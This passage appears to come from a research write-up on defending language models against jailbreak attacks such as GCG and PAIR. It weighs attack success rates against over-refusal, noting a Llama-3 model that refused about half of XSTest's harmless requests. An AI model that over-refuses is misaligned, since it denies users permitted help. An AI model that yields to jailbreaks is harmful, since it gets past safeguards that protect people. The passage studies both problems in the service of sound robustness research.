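Over-refusal also makes the transfer to GCG harder to interpret, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. Over-refusal can't fully explain the robustness, since PAIR still succeeded on 70% of requests to the Llama-3 model that refused about half of XSTest. A fair comparison would match models by how many harmless requests they answer. Hu and colleagues did this for the diffusion-written prompts. As they tuned their method so that the model answered more harmless requests, it stayed substantially more robust than models trained with CAT and MixAT with GCG examples. Even when it answered nearly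 as many as the original model, it was as robust as models trained with earlier methods, so its advantage doesn't come simply from refusing more.
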